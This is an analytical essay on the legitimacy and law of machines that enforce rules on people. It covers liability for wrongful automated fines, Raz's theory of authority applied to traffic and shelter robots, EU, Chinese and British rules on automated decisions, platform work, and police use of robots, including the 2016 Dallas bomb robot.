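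The directive mostly doesn't cover governments that only use a system, because it is aimed at manufacturers and others in the supply chain, such as importers. A police force that builds its own software could count as the manufacturer, but the rules concern products that people supply or start using as part of a commercial activity, which probably doesn't include issuing fines or recovering benefits. A person with a complaint against the state would usually have to rely on national law, which varies by country, or on the EU rule that states must compensate people for sufficiently serious breaches of EU law.

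The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make it easier to prove that someone had used AI carelessly, but withdrew it in 2025. The EU will therefore have a fairly strong common rule for when a robot breaks someone's leg, but the rules for when a robot gets someone wrongly fined will vary by country.

### Dividing the duties

A person who has been wronged shouldn't have to work out which of four organisations made the mistake. The agency or company that uses the system (the deployer) should correct the error and pay. If the maker was at fault, the deployer can try to recover the money from it. The deployer is better placed to do this than the person, who may have only a letter, because it has the contract, the records and the lawyers.

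Responsibility for preventing errors can then depend on what each party is able to know and change.

| Party | What it should do | What it should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Test the system in realistic conditions, publish its error rates and fix known faults | Faults it could have found, and weaknesses it hid |
| Deployer | Keep evidence, give reviewers enough time, and refund everyone affected by the same mistake | Every wrong penalty, whoever caused it |
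| Operator | Look at the evidence and report problems | Carelessness or dishonesty, given the time and information available |
| Official who chose the system | Get legal advice, record the reasons for using the system and decide in advance what would make them stop it | The decision to start and every decision to continue |

The official who chose the system is the easiest to overlook, because they may never see a case. Robodebt shows why their duties matter most, since an operator could have reviewed each debt carefully and still followed an unlawful formula. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that government budget rules require any legal advice on whether a proposal needs new legislation to accompany it to Cabinet. It also wanted agencies to make the rules behind their automated decisions available to independent experts. Either measure could have exposed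 the averaging before hundreds of thousands of people received a debt.

An official's duty continues after the system starts. Campbell and Leon didn't invent Robodebt, and many of the findings against them concern their failure to act after others had pointed out its problems. An agency could make this duty harder to avoid by naming one official for each system and requiring that person to review the latest error rate and appeal results before signing a renewal every year. The law should also let the agency penalise an official who resigns before an inquiry finishes, because otherwise the people with the most responsibility could avoid penalties most easily.

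Under this arrangement, a rider who is fined although he was wearing a helmet can go to the police, who cancel his fine and any others with the same cause. If the manufacturer knew that its software mistook dark helmets for hair and didn't tell the police, it must reimburse them. If it did tell them, the police chief who decided to issue fines anyway has to explain why. The clerk who approved 200 files in one morning should bear very little responsibility if her managers gave her only a few seconds for each one.

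## Can a machine's orders be legitimate?

Whether a police robot's authority is legitimate depends on how the police answer a rider who asks why he should do what a machine tells him, regardless of how many riders obey. A police force could buy an accurate robot and refund every wrong fine and still have no answer to that question.

A theory of whether a machine's orders can be legitimate has probably missed something if it treats a traffic light and a robot at the door of an emergency shelter alike. A traffic light gives orders all day, and hardly anyone finds it insulting. The robot, in this invented case, tells a man that he can't come in, during a storm that could kill him.

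### Raz's service conception

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz set out the most influential modern theory of authority in his 1986 book *The Morality of Freedom*. On his view, an authority is justified if people follow the reasons that already apply to them better by obeying it than by judging for themselves. He called this the normal justification thesis. The wider theory is known as the service conception, because it holds that an authority has to serve the people it directs.

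A driver at a junction already has reasons not to hit anyone or hold everyone up, but he can't see round the corner or agree with forty strangers on who goes first. The traffic light makes up for this by coordinating the drivers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), Raz thought the ability to coordinate people was a major source of political authority, and perhaps the main one.

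Raz also held that a legitimate order replaces a person's own reasons instead of being one more thing to weigh. Suppose a cyclist is right 90% of the time about whether it is safe to cross, and a robot with cameras on every side is right 98% of the time. If he always obeys the robot, he will be right 98% of the time. If he obeys only when he agrees, he will do what he would have done anyway and be right 90% of the time, so he benefits only by obeying when he disagrees. Raz allowed exceptions for clear mistakes, so the cyclist can ignore a signal that would send him into the path of a lorry.

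This seems to favour accurate machines, whether or not a person gives the order. But the machine must have better information than the person it is ordering. A rider already knows whether he is wearing a helmet, so a robot that detects this correctly 95% of the time gives him no new information. At most it can remind him or strengthen his resolve, which Raz did count as a service. The variable speed limits on English motorways are a better case for machine authority, because the software has data about a queue two miles ahead that the driver can't see.

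Another part of the theory, the dependence thesis, holds that orders should be based on reasons that already apply to the people who receive them. A city that moved its robots' stop-line threshold to collect more fines would fail this test. *The Service Conception* (Kirby, 2017) describes the thesis as requiring the authority to try to assess and weigh those reasons. A camera that measures the distance from a wheel to a line doesn't weigh reasons. The people who wrote the rule did, or should have, so any duty the rider has is probably a duty to obey them.

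Raz later added in *The Problem of Authority* (2006) that people must be able to find out whether an authority is legitimate. This is a problem for the Hangzhou robots, because a rider cannot check SUPCON's claims about their accuracy. Kirby finds other passages in which Raz seems not to require the person to believe in the authority. Placani (2021) argues in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* that people may have reason to act as if an authority were legitimate without believing that it is. A rider who moves back half a metre to be on the safe side could be an example.

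### When being right isn't enough

Raz limited his own theory with the independence condition. On some matters, it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of government psychologists who could choose a man's friends better than he would. He still has no duty to accept their choices.

Placani gives the example of a yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from the marina. A member who doesn't care about inflatable toys loses nothing important by letting the board decide. Most people likewise lose nothing important by letting someone else decide where they must stop at a red light. By contrast, the software behind a park loudspeaker might correctly predict which of a teenager's friends will get him into trouble, but it would have no authority to send them away. Orders to disperse are a harder case,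 because software that clears a public square also affects whom people can spend the evening with.

The independence condition doesn't help the man outside the shelter much, because he wants a bed more than he wants to make his own decision. Raz's main thesis helps more, if mistakes are weighed by how serious they are and not just counted. Suppose the robot wrongly turns away one person in every 100, but without it ten of those 100 would squeeze in when they should have gone to another shelter. The robot makes fewer mistakes. But if wrongly leaving someone in the storm is more than ten times as bad as letting in one person too many, people would do better to ignore the robot.

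Another problem is that giving good advice doesn't confer authority. The philosopher Stephen Darwall imagines a financial adviser whose clients would do better if they always followed her instructions. A client who ignores her may lose money, but he hasn't wronged her, and she has no standing to demand that he obey. Similarly, a satnav may have better traffic information than the driver, but the driver doesn't owe it obedience.

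Raz replied that a duty to follow an order doesn't have to be owed to whoever gives it. He could also say that the adviser only makes recommendations to people who want to make money, while a driver has to avoid hitting pedestrians whatever his goals are. That reply works better for the adviser than for the machine. Peter's *Political Authority and Expertise* quotes an opposing slogan, "No preemptive reasons without the standing to hold accountable." The philosopher Nathan Adams would add to Raz's theory that an authority must be trustworthy and must recognise the responsibility that comes with changing other people's duties. A robot can't take on that responsibility, so if Adams is right, the authority has to belong to the people who run it.

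### Orders in whose name?

Even a machine that always identified the safest rule couldn't settle what roads are for. Cyclists, shopkeepers and parents want different things from the same street, and none of them is simply mistaken. Democratic theorists argue that the fair way to settle such disagreements is a procedure that gives everyone an equal say. The losers have a duty to accept the result, because by refusing they would treat their own opinions as worth more than other people's. A machine that imposed the best answer would take away that equal say, even if it improved the traffic.

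*Public Conception of Political Authority* distinguishes acting "in our name" from acting only "for us". Unlike a kindly expert, who only acts for people, an elected council can act in their name, which makes them responsible for what it does. Hershovitz, in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, and Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, both argue that Raz's account fails to explain the authority of democracies. Raz knew of the complaint that he had overlooked a special bond between governments and citizens. Kirby explains that Raz gave consent and loyalty only a small role, in that they might make a government legitimate if it almost meets his conditions.

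Software makes the democratic worry more pressing because it concentrates power. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) gives the example of COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The head of the company that makes it could influence bail decisions in dozens of places by telling engineers to prefer one definition of fairness to another. Previously, one person could do that only through legislatures and courts. A supplier with robots in eight cities could change how far over the line counts as a violation in all of them, and voters can't remove its engineers.

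But nobody elected the engineer who timed the traffic lights either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that on the democratic view, the elected assembly has authority of its own, while officials and courts are instruments for carrying out its decisions. A machine can be an instrument too, as long as people whom voters can remove chose its rules and can change them. A council that can't find out or change the threshold its supplier set has given up part of its job. It can fix this with a better contract, without getting rid of the robot.

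The democratic objection applies equally to human officers. Hangzhou's riders can't vote out the national government, whether a robot or a person enforces its traffic laws.

A charity that runs a shelter isn't elected, and its right to control the door comes from owning or renting the building. Voters can demand laws about whom it may turn away, and if a city runs the shelter, they can vote against the mayor at the next election. Public rules need democratic control, but it works too slowly to help a man who is already outside in the storm, so it can't be the only protection for people at the door.

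### What people need explained

Lazar argues that people must be able to tell whether those who govern them are doing so legitimately. He calls this the publicity requirement. Meeting it requires explanations, which the powerful owe to the whole political community as well as to the person they have fined. Such explanations are hard to obtain because companies keep their systems secret, the systems have too many parts for anyone to follow, and the patterns that machine learning finds can be hard even for experts to interpret.

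John Danaher makes a related argument about what he calls algocracy, or government by algorithm. He models the argument on an older worry about rule by experts, that people may reasonably refuse to be ruled by someone if they can't check that person's claim to know better. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, he considers both resisting such systems and accommodating them, but doubts that either will work without putting other valuable things at risk. If he is right, a perfectly accurate system could still be illegitimate, because the public would have no real part in its decisions.

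*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* replies that opacity isn't wrong by itself, but makes a system illegitimate when it leads to violations of people's rights or of duties owed to them. The traffic light supports this, since few drivers could explain its wiring and that doesn't wrong them. People are opaque too, as an officer can't describe how her brain recognised a bare head.

In Lazar's view, whether an explanation is adequate depends on what its audience needs it for. Someone who wants to build a Lego castle needs instructions, not a history of the castle. A rider accused of crossing the stop line needs the rule, the photograph and a way to challenge the accusation. The public needs to know who set the threshold and how often the robot is wrong. Neither the rider nor the public needs an account of every number in the software. This answers much of Danaher's worry about a traffic robot,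 but less of his worry about software that weighs hundreds of facts about a person.

If the robot at the shelter says the building is full, the man can look through the window or ask someone who is leaving. But if it says his risk score is 71, he can't do anything with that answer.

Explanations can also be too easy to produce. Nevada planned to have AI draft rulings on contested unemployment benefits, which a human referee would review and sign. This was meant to cut the time from three hours to five minutes, according to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025). A language model can write plausible reasons for either result. A referee with five minutes may sign an argument that nobody has thought through, and the claimant would have no way to tell. One true sentence, such as "your front wheel was 40 centimetres over the line", would be more valuable than such an argument.

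*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) says that legitimacy requires reasons, identifiable authors and a real chance of reconsideration, and warns that without all three the result is "governance by no one". When a traffic light sticks on red, by contrast, people know that the council or the highways department has to fix it.

### Understanding and mercy

Suppose that voters control the system and that it gives a perfect explanation of each decision. A woman cycles through a red light because her child has collapsed at school, and every fact in the record is correct. She wants someone to understand what happened and let her off, which a more accurate decision wouldn't give her.

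A programmer can't write an exception for every such case, and it also matters who the judge is. A person who might one day be in the woman's place can understand what the fine means to her, and punishing her without anyone considering that treats her as a file to process. Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that deciding about people involves special emotional and moral considerations. They reject the common argument that machines must be an improvement because human decisions are so flawed.

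Some people conclude that everyone has a right to a human decision. Huq (2020) examines the possible justifications for such a right in *A Right to a Human Decision* and finds none convincing. He would prefer a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them (*A Right to a Better Decision*, The Regulatory Review). A decision by a tired official who dislikes the woman's accent would still satisfy a right to a human decision. Human leniency can also be unequal, as with the Florida officers who gave white drivers more discounts.

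Adams-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, similarly argues that Europe's legal version of this right has neither made decisions accurate nor protected dignity. He argues that the law should support people's agency in other ways instead of relying on a human in the loop.

Huq's doubts are convincing about the first decision. They are weaker against the argument for mercy, because whether a decision is "better" depends on how it is measured. If the police measure decisions by how often they match the rule, letting the woman off counts as a mistake. She can also ask for less than a right to a human decision. She can accept that a machine recorded the violation and still ask to be heard, before the fine becomes final, by someone with the power to cancel it. That would cost much less than having a person decide every case, and she would not be treated only as a file.

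The dignity objection doesn't apply to the traffic light, because the light turns red for everyone without judging them, and any judging happens later. The objection is harder to dismiss for the shelter robot, but putting a person at the door isn't the only remedy. The charity could set the robot to let everyone in when the temperature falls below freezing. That rule might save more lives than a kind doorkeeper who goes home at ten, because it would apply all night.

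### Do people think machine decisions are fair?

Public opinion shows which of the objections people feel, but it can't settle whether an order is legitimate, since people sometimes accept unjust rulers and reject fair ones. Public opinion may also affect the law. Shany (2023) lists broad political support among the grounds that have been used to justify new human rights.

People tend to rate algorithmic assessments as less fair and trustworthy than identical human ones, according to a study cited in *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025). Worse results can't explain the difference, since the assessments were the same. Another study it cites found that giving reasons makes public bodies' decisions seem fairer. The second finding fits the explanation objection well, but it fits the dignity objection less well because a written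 reason doesn't provide anyone who can show mercy.

The task matters too. In 2018 Min Kyung Lee found that people thought software was about as fair as a human manager at scheduling work but less fair at hiring. Timing the traffic lights at a junction resembles scheduling, while deciding whether a rider has a good excuse is closer to hiring.

People might want a human procedure only because it catches mistakes. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) raises this possibility about recruitment. Older research suggests people want more than that. In a 1990 experiment by Allan Lind and colleagues, students who could give their opinion only after a decision was made still thought the process was fairer than students with no say did. In 2022, Henrietta Lyons and colleagues asked people how they would want an algorithm's decision reviewed. Respondents preferred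 a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer.

Still, people are not necessarily happy with human institutions. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), participants on average considered both hiring and bail decisions unfair. Telling them that hiring is unjust to marginalised groups lowered their rating of the procedure, but this explained only about 1% of the variation in their answers. They seem to have already had a low opinion.

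What people feel is fair can also differ from what passes a formal test, such as equal error rates for different groups. *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (2026) tries to connect the two. A police force would have to examine both, since riders could resent an even-handed robot or like a biased one. Most of the research concerns jobs, bail or benefits, and it often uses imaginary cases. There appears to be no published study of whether riders feel that a correction from a robot is less fair than the same correction from an officer.

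### Changing one thing at the shelter door

In the worst case, the shelter robot judges from a man's face and voice that he is likely to cause trouble, locks him out and gives him nobody to call. It isn't a legitimate authority on any of these accounts. Changing one feature of the case at a time shows how much each feature matters.

If the same robot worked at a museum, it would be wrong just as often and just as hard to argue with, but a visitor it turned away would lose only an afternoon. He could reasonably complain that it judged him by his face, though few people would call that an outrage. At the shelter, if the robot is wrong about 1% of the 2,000 people it refuses in a winter, 20 people are left out in the cold by mistake.

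If the robot at the shelter had a button that reached a manager who could open the door within a minute, a mistake would leave most people in the storm for only a minute. The man would have to be able to use it without a phone and without speaking the local language. An appeal form answered in 28 days would be useless here.

Finally, the robot could report a decision instead of making one. If the manager declares the shelter full at eight o'clock and the robot tells people so, it is much like a sign, and anyone who objects knows whose decision to object to. But this doesn't help a person who is turned away if the manager was wrong. And if two people leave at nine and the robot still says "full", it is repeating a decision after the reason for it has gone. A robot that counts people through the door and applies a limit of 100 would correct itself. It would be making a decision, but one that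 anybody could check by counting.

Reporting a decision therefore helps less than it first seems to, and the button at the shelter helps more. The traffic light does well on all three counts. Its orders usually delay people by a minute, it applies a rule that officials chose, and a driver who gets a ticket can dispute it later. The same traffic light would lose these advantages, and people would be right to object, if it held particular drivers at red because software had scored them as impatient and nobody would tell them their scores.

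### The police cap

A police uniform signals to people that the wearer has legal powers, can listen to them and will answer for what happens. The Hangzhou robot wears a police cap but can't arrest anyone, accept an excuse or face discipline. A rider may think he has to obey it as he would an officer, and someone fleeing an attacker may run to it for help. A cap can't give the robot legal authority, which always depends on a rule that confers the power, as *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) explains.

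A human face could also mislead people by suggesting that there is someone to plead with, which a locked door with a notice doesn't do. The man at the shelter might spend several minutes explaining himself to a robot that can't change its decision, and he might later feel humiliated.

The case for the uniform is that it shows where an order comes from. A grey box that told riders to move back could belong to the police, a shop or a prankster. Raz argues that people must be able to know whether an authority is legitimate. This supports clear markings, because a rider can't check a robot's authority until he knows whose robot it is. It also counts against police-style colours on a shopping centre's robot, because they would suggest a public authority that its owner doesn't have.

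A robot can show whose orders it is giving without imitating an officer. A traffic robot could carry the police force's name and colours, as police cars do, along with a number for complaints and a notice that it is automatic and can't issue fines. People would probably obey it almost as often without a human shape, since experiments have found no clear sign that the shape makes them more likely to comply.

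## What does the law let machines decide and do to people?

The law controls machines more strictly at later stages of enforcement than at the start. Almost any property owner can install a loudspeaker that tells people to move. The law sets more conditions on using machines to fine or dismiss people, and in California police need approval from local politicians before using any remote-controlled ground robot.

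### What a robot's recording is worth in China

China's Administrative Penalty Law governs fines and other penalties that officials impose without going to court. The law dates from 1996, and the current version took effect on 15 July 2021, according to China Justice Observer's *Administrative Penalty Law of China (2021)* (2021).

Article 41 of the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021) covers electronic monitoring. An agency must check that its equipment is lawful and meets technical standards, mark it clearly and publish its location. Staff must then review the recordings, and the agency can't use a recording as evidence for a penalty unless it passes the review. The agency must also promptly tell the person what they are accused of, and make it easy for them to look up the case and respond.

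This fits what happens in Hangzhou, where the robots send their records to people at an early warning centre. But Article 41 doesn't fully explain why the robots only warn and refer. It doesn't require a warning, and it lets a machine supply the evidence for a fine once staff have reviewed it. Under it, the police could skip the reminders and have the robots send every violation to the centre.

Article 42 better explains why a robot can't impose the penalty itself. Only qualified law enforcement officers can do that, and normally at least two must be involved. A simpler procedure covers fines of up to 200 yuan (roughly $30) and formal warnings, which also count as penalties under Chinese law. The officer has to show an identity card, fill in a numbered form, sign or stamp it, and hand it over on the spot. A robot that asks a rider to step back hasn't done any of this, so its request is a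 reminder, not a formal warning.

Article 33 may explain why the robots give reminders. It bars penalties for anyone who commits a minor violation, corrects it promptly and causes no harm. A rider who rolls back half a metre when the robot speaks may qualify, and a record of him would then be of little use.

These connections are inferences from the text of the law. Neither SUPCON nor the Hangzhou police appear to have explained the robots' design this way, and they may have chosen reminders simply because people resent them less than fines.

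Article 41 could cause problems if the police want to use the robots' records for fines. Under the law, an agency is supposed to publish where its equipment is, but the upgraded robots can plan a route from one position to another. If the police published a list of junctions, a rider might still object that the robot had recorded him somewhere else.

### When a decision counts as automated

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, limits decisions that software makes alone. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

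A reminder to wear a helmet probably doesn't affect anyone enough to count. A fine counts because it creates a legal duty to pay. Software that refuses someone a bed in an emergency shelter would almost certainly count too, even if the person had no legal right to the bed.

The EU's highest court, the CJEU (2023), treats Article 22 as a general ban that applies even if the affected person never invokes it. A decision can be automated only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. In each case the person must at least be able to get a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision.

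The word "solely" seems to let an organisation avoid the ban by having a person sign whatever the software recommends. The court partly closed this loophole in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. A woman who had been refused a loan after a bad report from SCHUFA asked the company what data it held about her and how it had reached her score. SCHUFA described its method in broad terms but claimed the details were a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

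The court ruled that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA could have avoided the rules because it didn't refuse the loan, and the bank couldn't have explained a score it hadn't calculated. The court left a German court to decide whether national law properly authorised credit scores, rather than banning them.

The court didn't say how often lenders must follow a score for it to count as a decision. It relied on the German court's finding that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If a security company scores visitors to a shopping centre as likely thieves, and guards remove nearly everyone with a high score, the score could count as a decision even though a guard walks each visitor to the door. The argument would be weaker if the guards watched the video first and let half of the visitors stay.

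If the software and the reviewer belong to the same organisation, the main issue is whether the reviewer really decides anything. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam considered the cases of Uber drivers who had lost their accounts after software flagged them for fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic. A clerk who approves 200 files in a morning without opening the photographs could face similar criticism.

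### A right to an explanation

A second case began when an Austrian woman couldn't get a €10-a-month mobile phone contract. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency, had assessed her as not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, the agency gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good.

In February 2025 the CJEU ruled that people have a right to an explanation of how an automated decision about them was reached, so that they can contest it. The company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a form the person can understand. Neither a complicated formula nor a long description of every step is enough. For a credit score, it might be enough to explain how different personal data would have changed the result. Similarly, a person accused of stopping over a line could be told how much further back the wheel needed to be.

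A company can't refuse access simply by claiming a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person can see. Austrian law had generally let companies refuse access in such cases, and the court ruled that this blanket exclusion was incompatible with the GDPR.

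The court interpreted the existing wording of Article 22 in the SCHUFA ruling, and Article 15, which lets people find out how their data is used, in the Dun & Bradstreet ruling. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22. The change would let a company automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it.

### Weaker rights against the police

A separate EU law, the Law Enforcement Directive, applies when police forces handle data to prevent or investigate crimes. Member states had to put it into national law by May 2018. Article 11 bans decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them, unless EU or national law authorises such decisions. The authorising law must include safeguards, including at least the right to have a human intervene.

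The directive is stricter than the GDPR in one respect, because a police force can't rely on consent or a contract. But the directive has no equivalent of the GDPR clause behind the Dun & Bradstreet ruling. On paper, someone refused a €10 phone contract can therefore have a clearer right to an explanation than someone penalised by a police robot, although a person who challenges a fine in court may still get to see the evidence. Which law applies to a traffic fine can depend on which authority issues it and whether the violation counts as a crime.

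Britain has relaxed its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, lets organisations leave most decisions that significantly affect people to software alone. They must tell the person about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention if asked. Stricter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

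The Act defines a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", so a clerk who approves everything should not count. But the consequences of lacking that involvement are now smaller in Britain. An EU company whose human review is a formality may have broken a ban, whereas a British company can often admit that software made the decision and offer a review afterwards.

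British police got similar freedom. They can even withhold the safeguards for some reasons, such as to avoid harming an investigation, as long as a person reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. That delay could be harmless if the decision is to look at a file again, but not if it is to send armed officers.

### The AI Act's rules on oversight

The EU's AI Act instead regulates how companies design and use systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, a person must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use, which includes being able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Another article requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

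Article 14 has an extra rule for systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities if the requirement would be disproportionate. The two people may still make the same mistake if they check the same blurred photograph.

The law lists high-risk systems by purpose. Only some enforcement software is on the list, and many machines that give orders aren't clearly on it.

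| Use | Status under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether to grant or reclaim a public benefit | High-risk |
| Sorting emergency calls or deciding where to send police first | High-risk |
| Monitoring workers or deciding whom to dismiss | High-risk |
| Identifying people by their faces from a distance | High-risk, and largely banned for live police use in public places |
| Predicting for the police whether someone will commit a crime | High-risk, or banned if based only on profiling or personality |
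| Detecting a rider without a helmet and playing a reminder | Not listed as such |
| Telling a trespasser to leave private property | Not listed as such |

A scheme like Robodebt would be on the Act's high-risk list if it used AI, though its simple averaging might not meet the Act's definition of AI. A traffic robot might also be on the list if it served as a safety component in managing road traffic. The Hangzhou robots copy the traffic lights, but a robot that decided by itself when cars should stop would be much more likely to count as high-risk.

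Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. A few days before that date, the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. Makers don't have to comply with Article 14 until then. Some other parts of the Act already apply, including its bans.

The delay gives authorities and companies time to write technical standards. Without them, a maker may not know what counts as effective oversight. But the delay also lets a benefits agency introduce new software in early 2027 without meeting the Act's oversight rules, though the agency would still have to comply with the GDPR.

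### When an app fires someone

Delivery and taxi apps use software to enforce their own rules. It can detect that a courier has refused too many orders, classify this as a breach and lock his account, so he loses his income without speaking to a manager.

The EU's Platform Work Directive requires a person to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account, and the platform has to give the reasons in writing. The worker can ask for a review and should get an answer within two weeks. These rules protect self-employed workers as well as employees. They go further than Article 22 of the GDPR, which lets a company automate some decisions and offer human intervention afterwards.

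Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) adds that platforms can't monitor workers' private conversations, track them off duty or predict whether they will join a union. Platforms also have to consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing an automated system.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Only four of the 27 did so (Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia), according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), which cites a count by EUobserver. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of it, and about ten other states had finished consultations or published plans. In late November, Human Rights Watch had counted only Estonia, Italy and Slovakia, and found that eight states, including Germany, hadn't published a draft.

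The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* reports that the Commission urged states to adopt the directive "swiftly, fully and effectively". The Commission can also take states that adopt it late to court, where they can be fined. In 2025 Germany had to pay €34 million for its delay in adopting a directive on whistle-blowers.

Until a directive becomes part of national law, a worker generally can't use it to sue a private company. If an app locked a Berlin courier's account on 3 December, he would have to rely on German law or on Article 22 of the GDPR, as the Uber drivers did. He might still win, but he would have to argue about whether a person was meaningfully involved and whether an exception applied. Under the directive, the platform would have to show him a decision made by a person.

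California adopted a similar restriction in September 2026, banning employers from letting AI alone decide to fire someone. The governor had vetoed a broader bill on automated management a year earlier. The ban would normally take effect on 1 January 2027. As with Article 22, its reach will depend largely on whether a manager who accepts the software's recommendation without checking it counts as having made the decision.

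### Robots that kill

In July 2016, Micah Johnson shot and killed five police officers in Dallas and took cover in a college building, where he exchanged fire with police. When negotiations failed, officers attached about half a kilogram of explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, drove it close to him and set off the charge.

It appears to have been the first time American police used a robot to kill someone. The police chief said that other options would have put his officers in grave danger, and a grand jury decided in 2018 not to charge anyone. The robot didn't decide anything, so the usual legal test for deadly force applied. Under the US Constitution, police may generally use such force only if they have good reason to believe that a person poses a serious threat to their lives or to someone else's.

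San Francisco considered writing a rule in advance on when police robots could use force. A California law that took effect in 2022 requires police to get local politicians' approval for their policies on military equipment, including remote-controlled ground robots. A member of the city's Board of Supervisors proposed banning robots from using force against anyone. The police rewrote the draft to allow deadly force when lives were at imminent risk and no other option was as good. They said they didn't plan to arm robots with guns but might use robots to carry explosives.

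On 29 November 2022 the board approved the policy by 8 votes to 3, after amending it so that only a few senior officers could authorise such an attack. Protests followed, and a week later the board reversed its decision, banned the use of robots to kill for the time being and sent the issue back to a committee. Police in nearby Oakland had already dropped a similar idea.

The reversal shows that the approval law gave people in San Francisco a chance to object before police could use a robot to kill, though it doesn't settle whether armed robots are a bad idea. Dallas residents didn't learn that their police could kill with a robot until the police had done it.

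The United States has little other law on armed robots. A 2018 federal law bans weapons on drones unless the aviation authority allows them, but it doesn't cover robots on the ground. In a survey of the law up to 2023, Isaacs and colleagues found that only seven states had dealt with armed police drones and that ground robots were barely regulated. Bills in New York and California would have banned robots from using force or required local approval for it. Several manufacturers, including Boston Dynamics, have promised not to arm their general-purpose robots, but one company's promise doesn't bind its competitors or prevent police from attaching explosives to a robot themselves.

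### A robot has no life to defend

The law lets police officers shoot someone who is about to shoot them, because they may protect their own lives. A robot has no life to protect. Isaacs and colleagues therefore argue that shooting at a robot hardly gives the police grounds to use force, even though shooting at an officer might.

They base this on a difference between two kinds of police rules. Some limit officers, such as the rule that they must get a warrant before searching a home. These should usually apply to robots too, because an unjustified search is just as harmful when a machine does it. Others give officers extra powers because their work is dangerous. For example, American police who stop someone can sometimes pat down the person's clothes for weapons. An operator a kilometre away can't be stabbed, so there is no reason to give the robot the same power.

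But people also use force to protect others. A gunman who destroys a robot may be holding hostages or about to walk into a crowd. The police could then justify deadly force by the danger to those people, even if the robot itself was safe. Isaacs and colleagues recognise that some places may want to allow robotic force in narrow circumstances, such as against a barricaded active shooter.

Dallas is a harder case than a hostage-taking because the people most at risk were police officers. Johnson had already killed five and was still armed, so the officers around him had reason to fear for their lives. But the robot meant they didn't have to approach him. The danger may not have been immediate enough to justify killing him if they could have stayed behind cover and waited. But if he could have fired on people from where he was, someone else might have died while they waited. The argument about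 robots doesn't show which was true, but it does mean that the risk of him shooting the robot couldn't justify killing him.

A robot may also give police better options than a bomb. Officers often can't use a Taser on an armed person because they would have to get too close, but a robot could approach for them. The operator would have less reason to panic and could wait to see whether the object in someone's hand was a gun.

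However, the distance could make force more likely. Isaacs and colleagues worry that operators may find it easier to hurt someone they see only on a screen, and that each person may feel less responsible when several share a decision. They also point out that more people in a calm room might make a better decision, and call for more research. There have been too few police cases to settle the question.

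### Proposed rules for police robots

The proposals in *Regulating Police Robots* would forbid police to use weapons that choose to kill by themselves. The paper also makes a strong case against arming police robots at all. For places that do it anyway, it suggests four conditions:

- The operator must make serious efforts to calm the situation, since they aren't in danger.
- Lawmakers should consider allowing force by robot only where it replaces deadly force with something less dangerous.
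- The weapon should stay locked until a supervisor approves its use and certifies that it follows the rules.
- Independent reviewers should examine every use of force and publish their findings.

The second condition would probably have ruled out the Dallas bomb, which replaced one kind of deadly force with another. It would still allow a robot with a Taser if officers would otherwise have to shoot.

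Most of the other proposals deal with everyday enforcement. Elected politicians would have to authorise each type of robot, defined narrowly enough that police would have to ask again if they wanted a more capable model. Approval for a talking traffic robot, for example, wouldn't cover one that could grab people. It would therefore be an advantage for the definitions to become outdated, which people writing rules for software normally try to avoid. Police would also have to publish where they send robots and what the robots achieve, and get a warrant before using the robots' data to trace someone's movements over time.

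Isaacs and colleagues also want lawmakers to reconsider penalties when machines catch more people. Suppose a city fines people $100 for a violation and catches 1% of cases, so each violation costs $1 on average. If robots raise the detection rate to 50%, the average rises to $50, and the city would have to cut the fine to $2 to bring it back to $1. The city might prefer a higher average if the violation is dangerous, but it should choose that average deliberately. It could also allow some leeway, such as ticketing a car in a no-standing zone only after 15 minutes.

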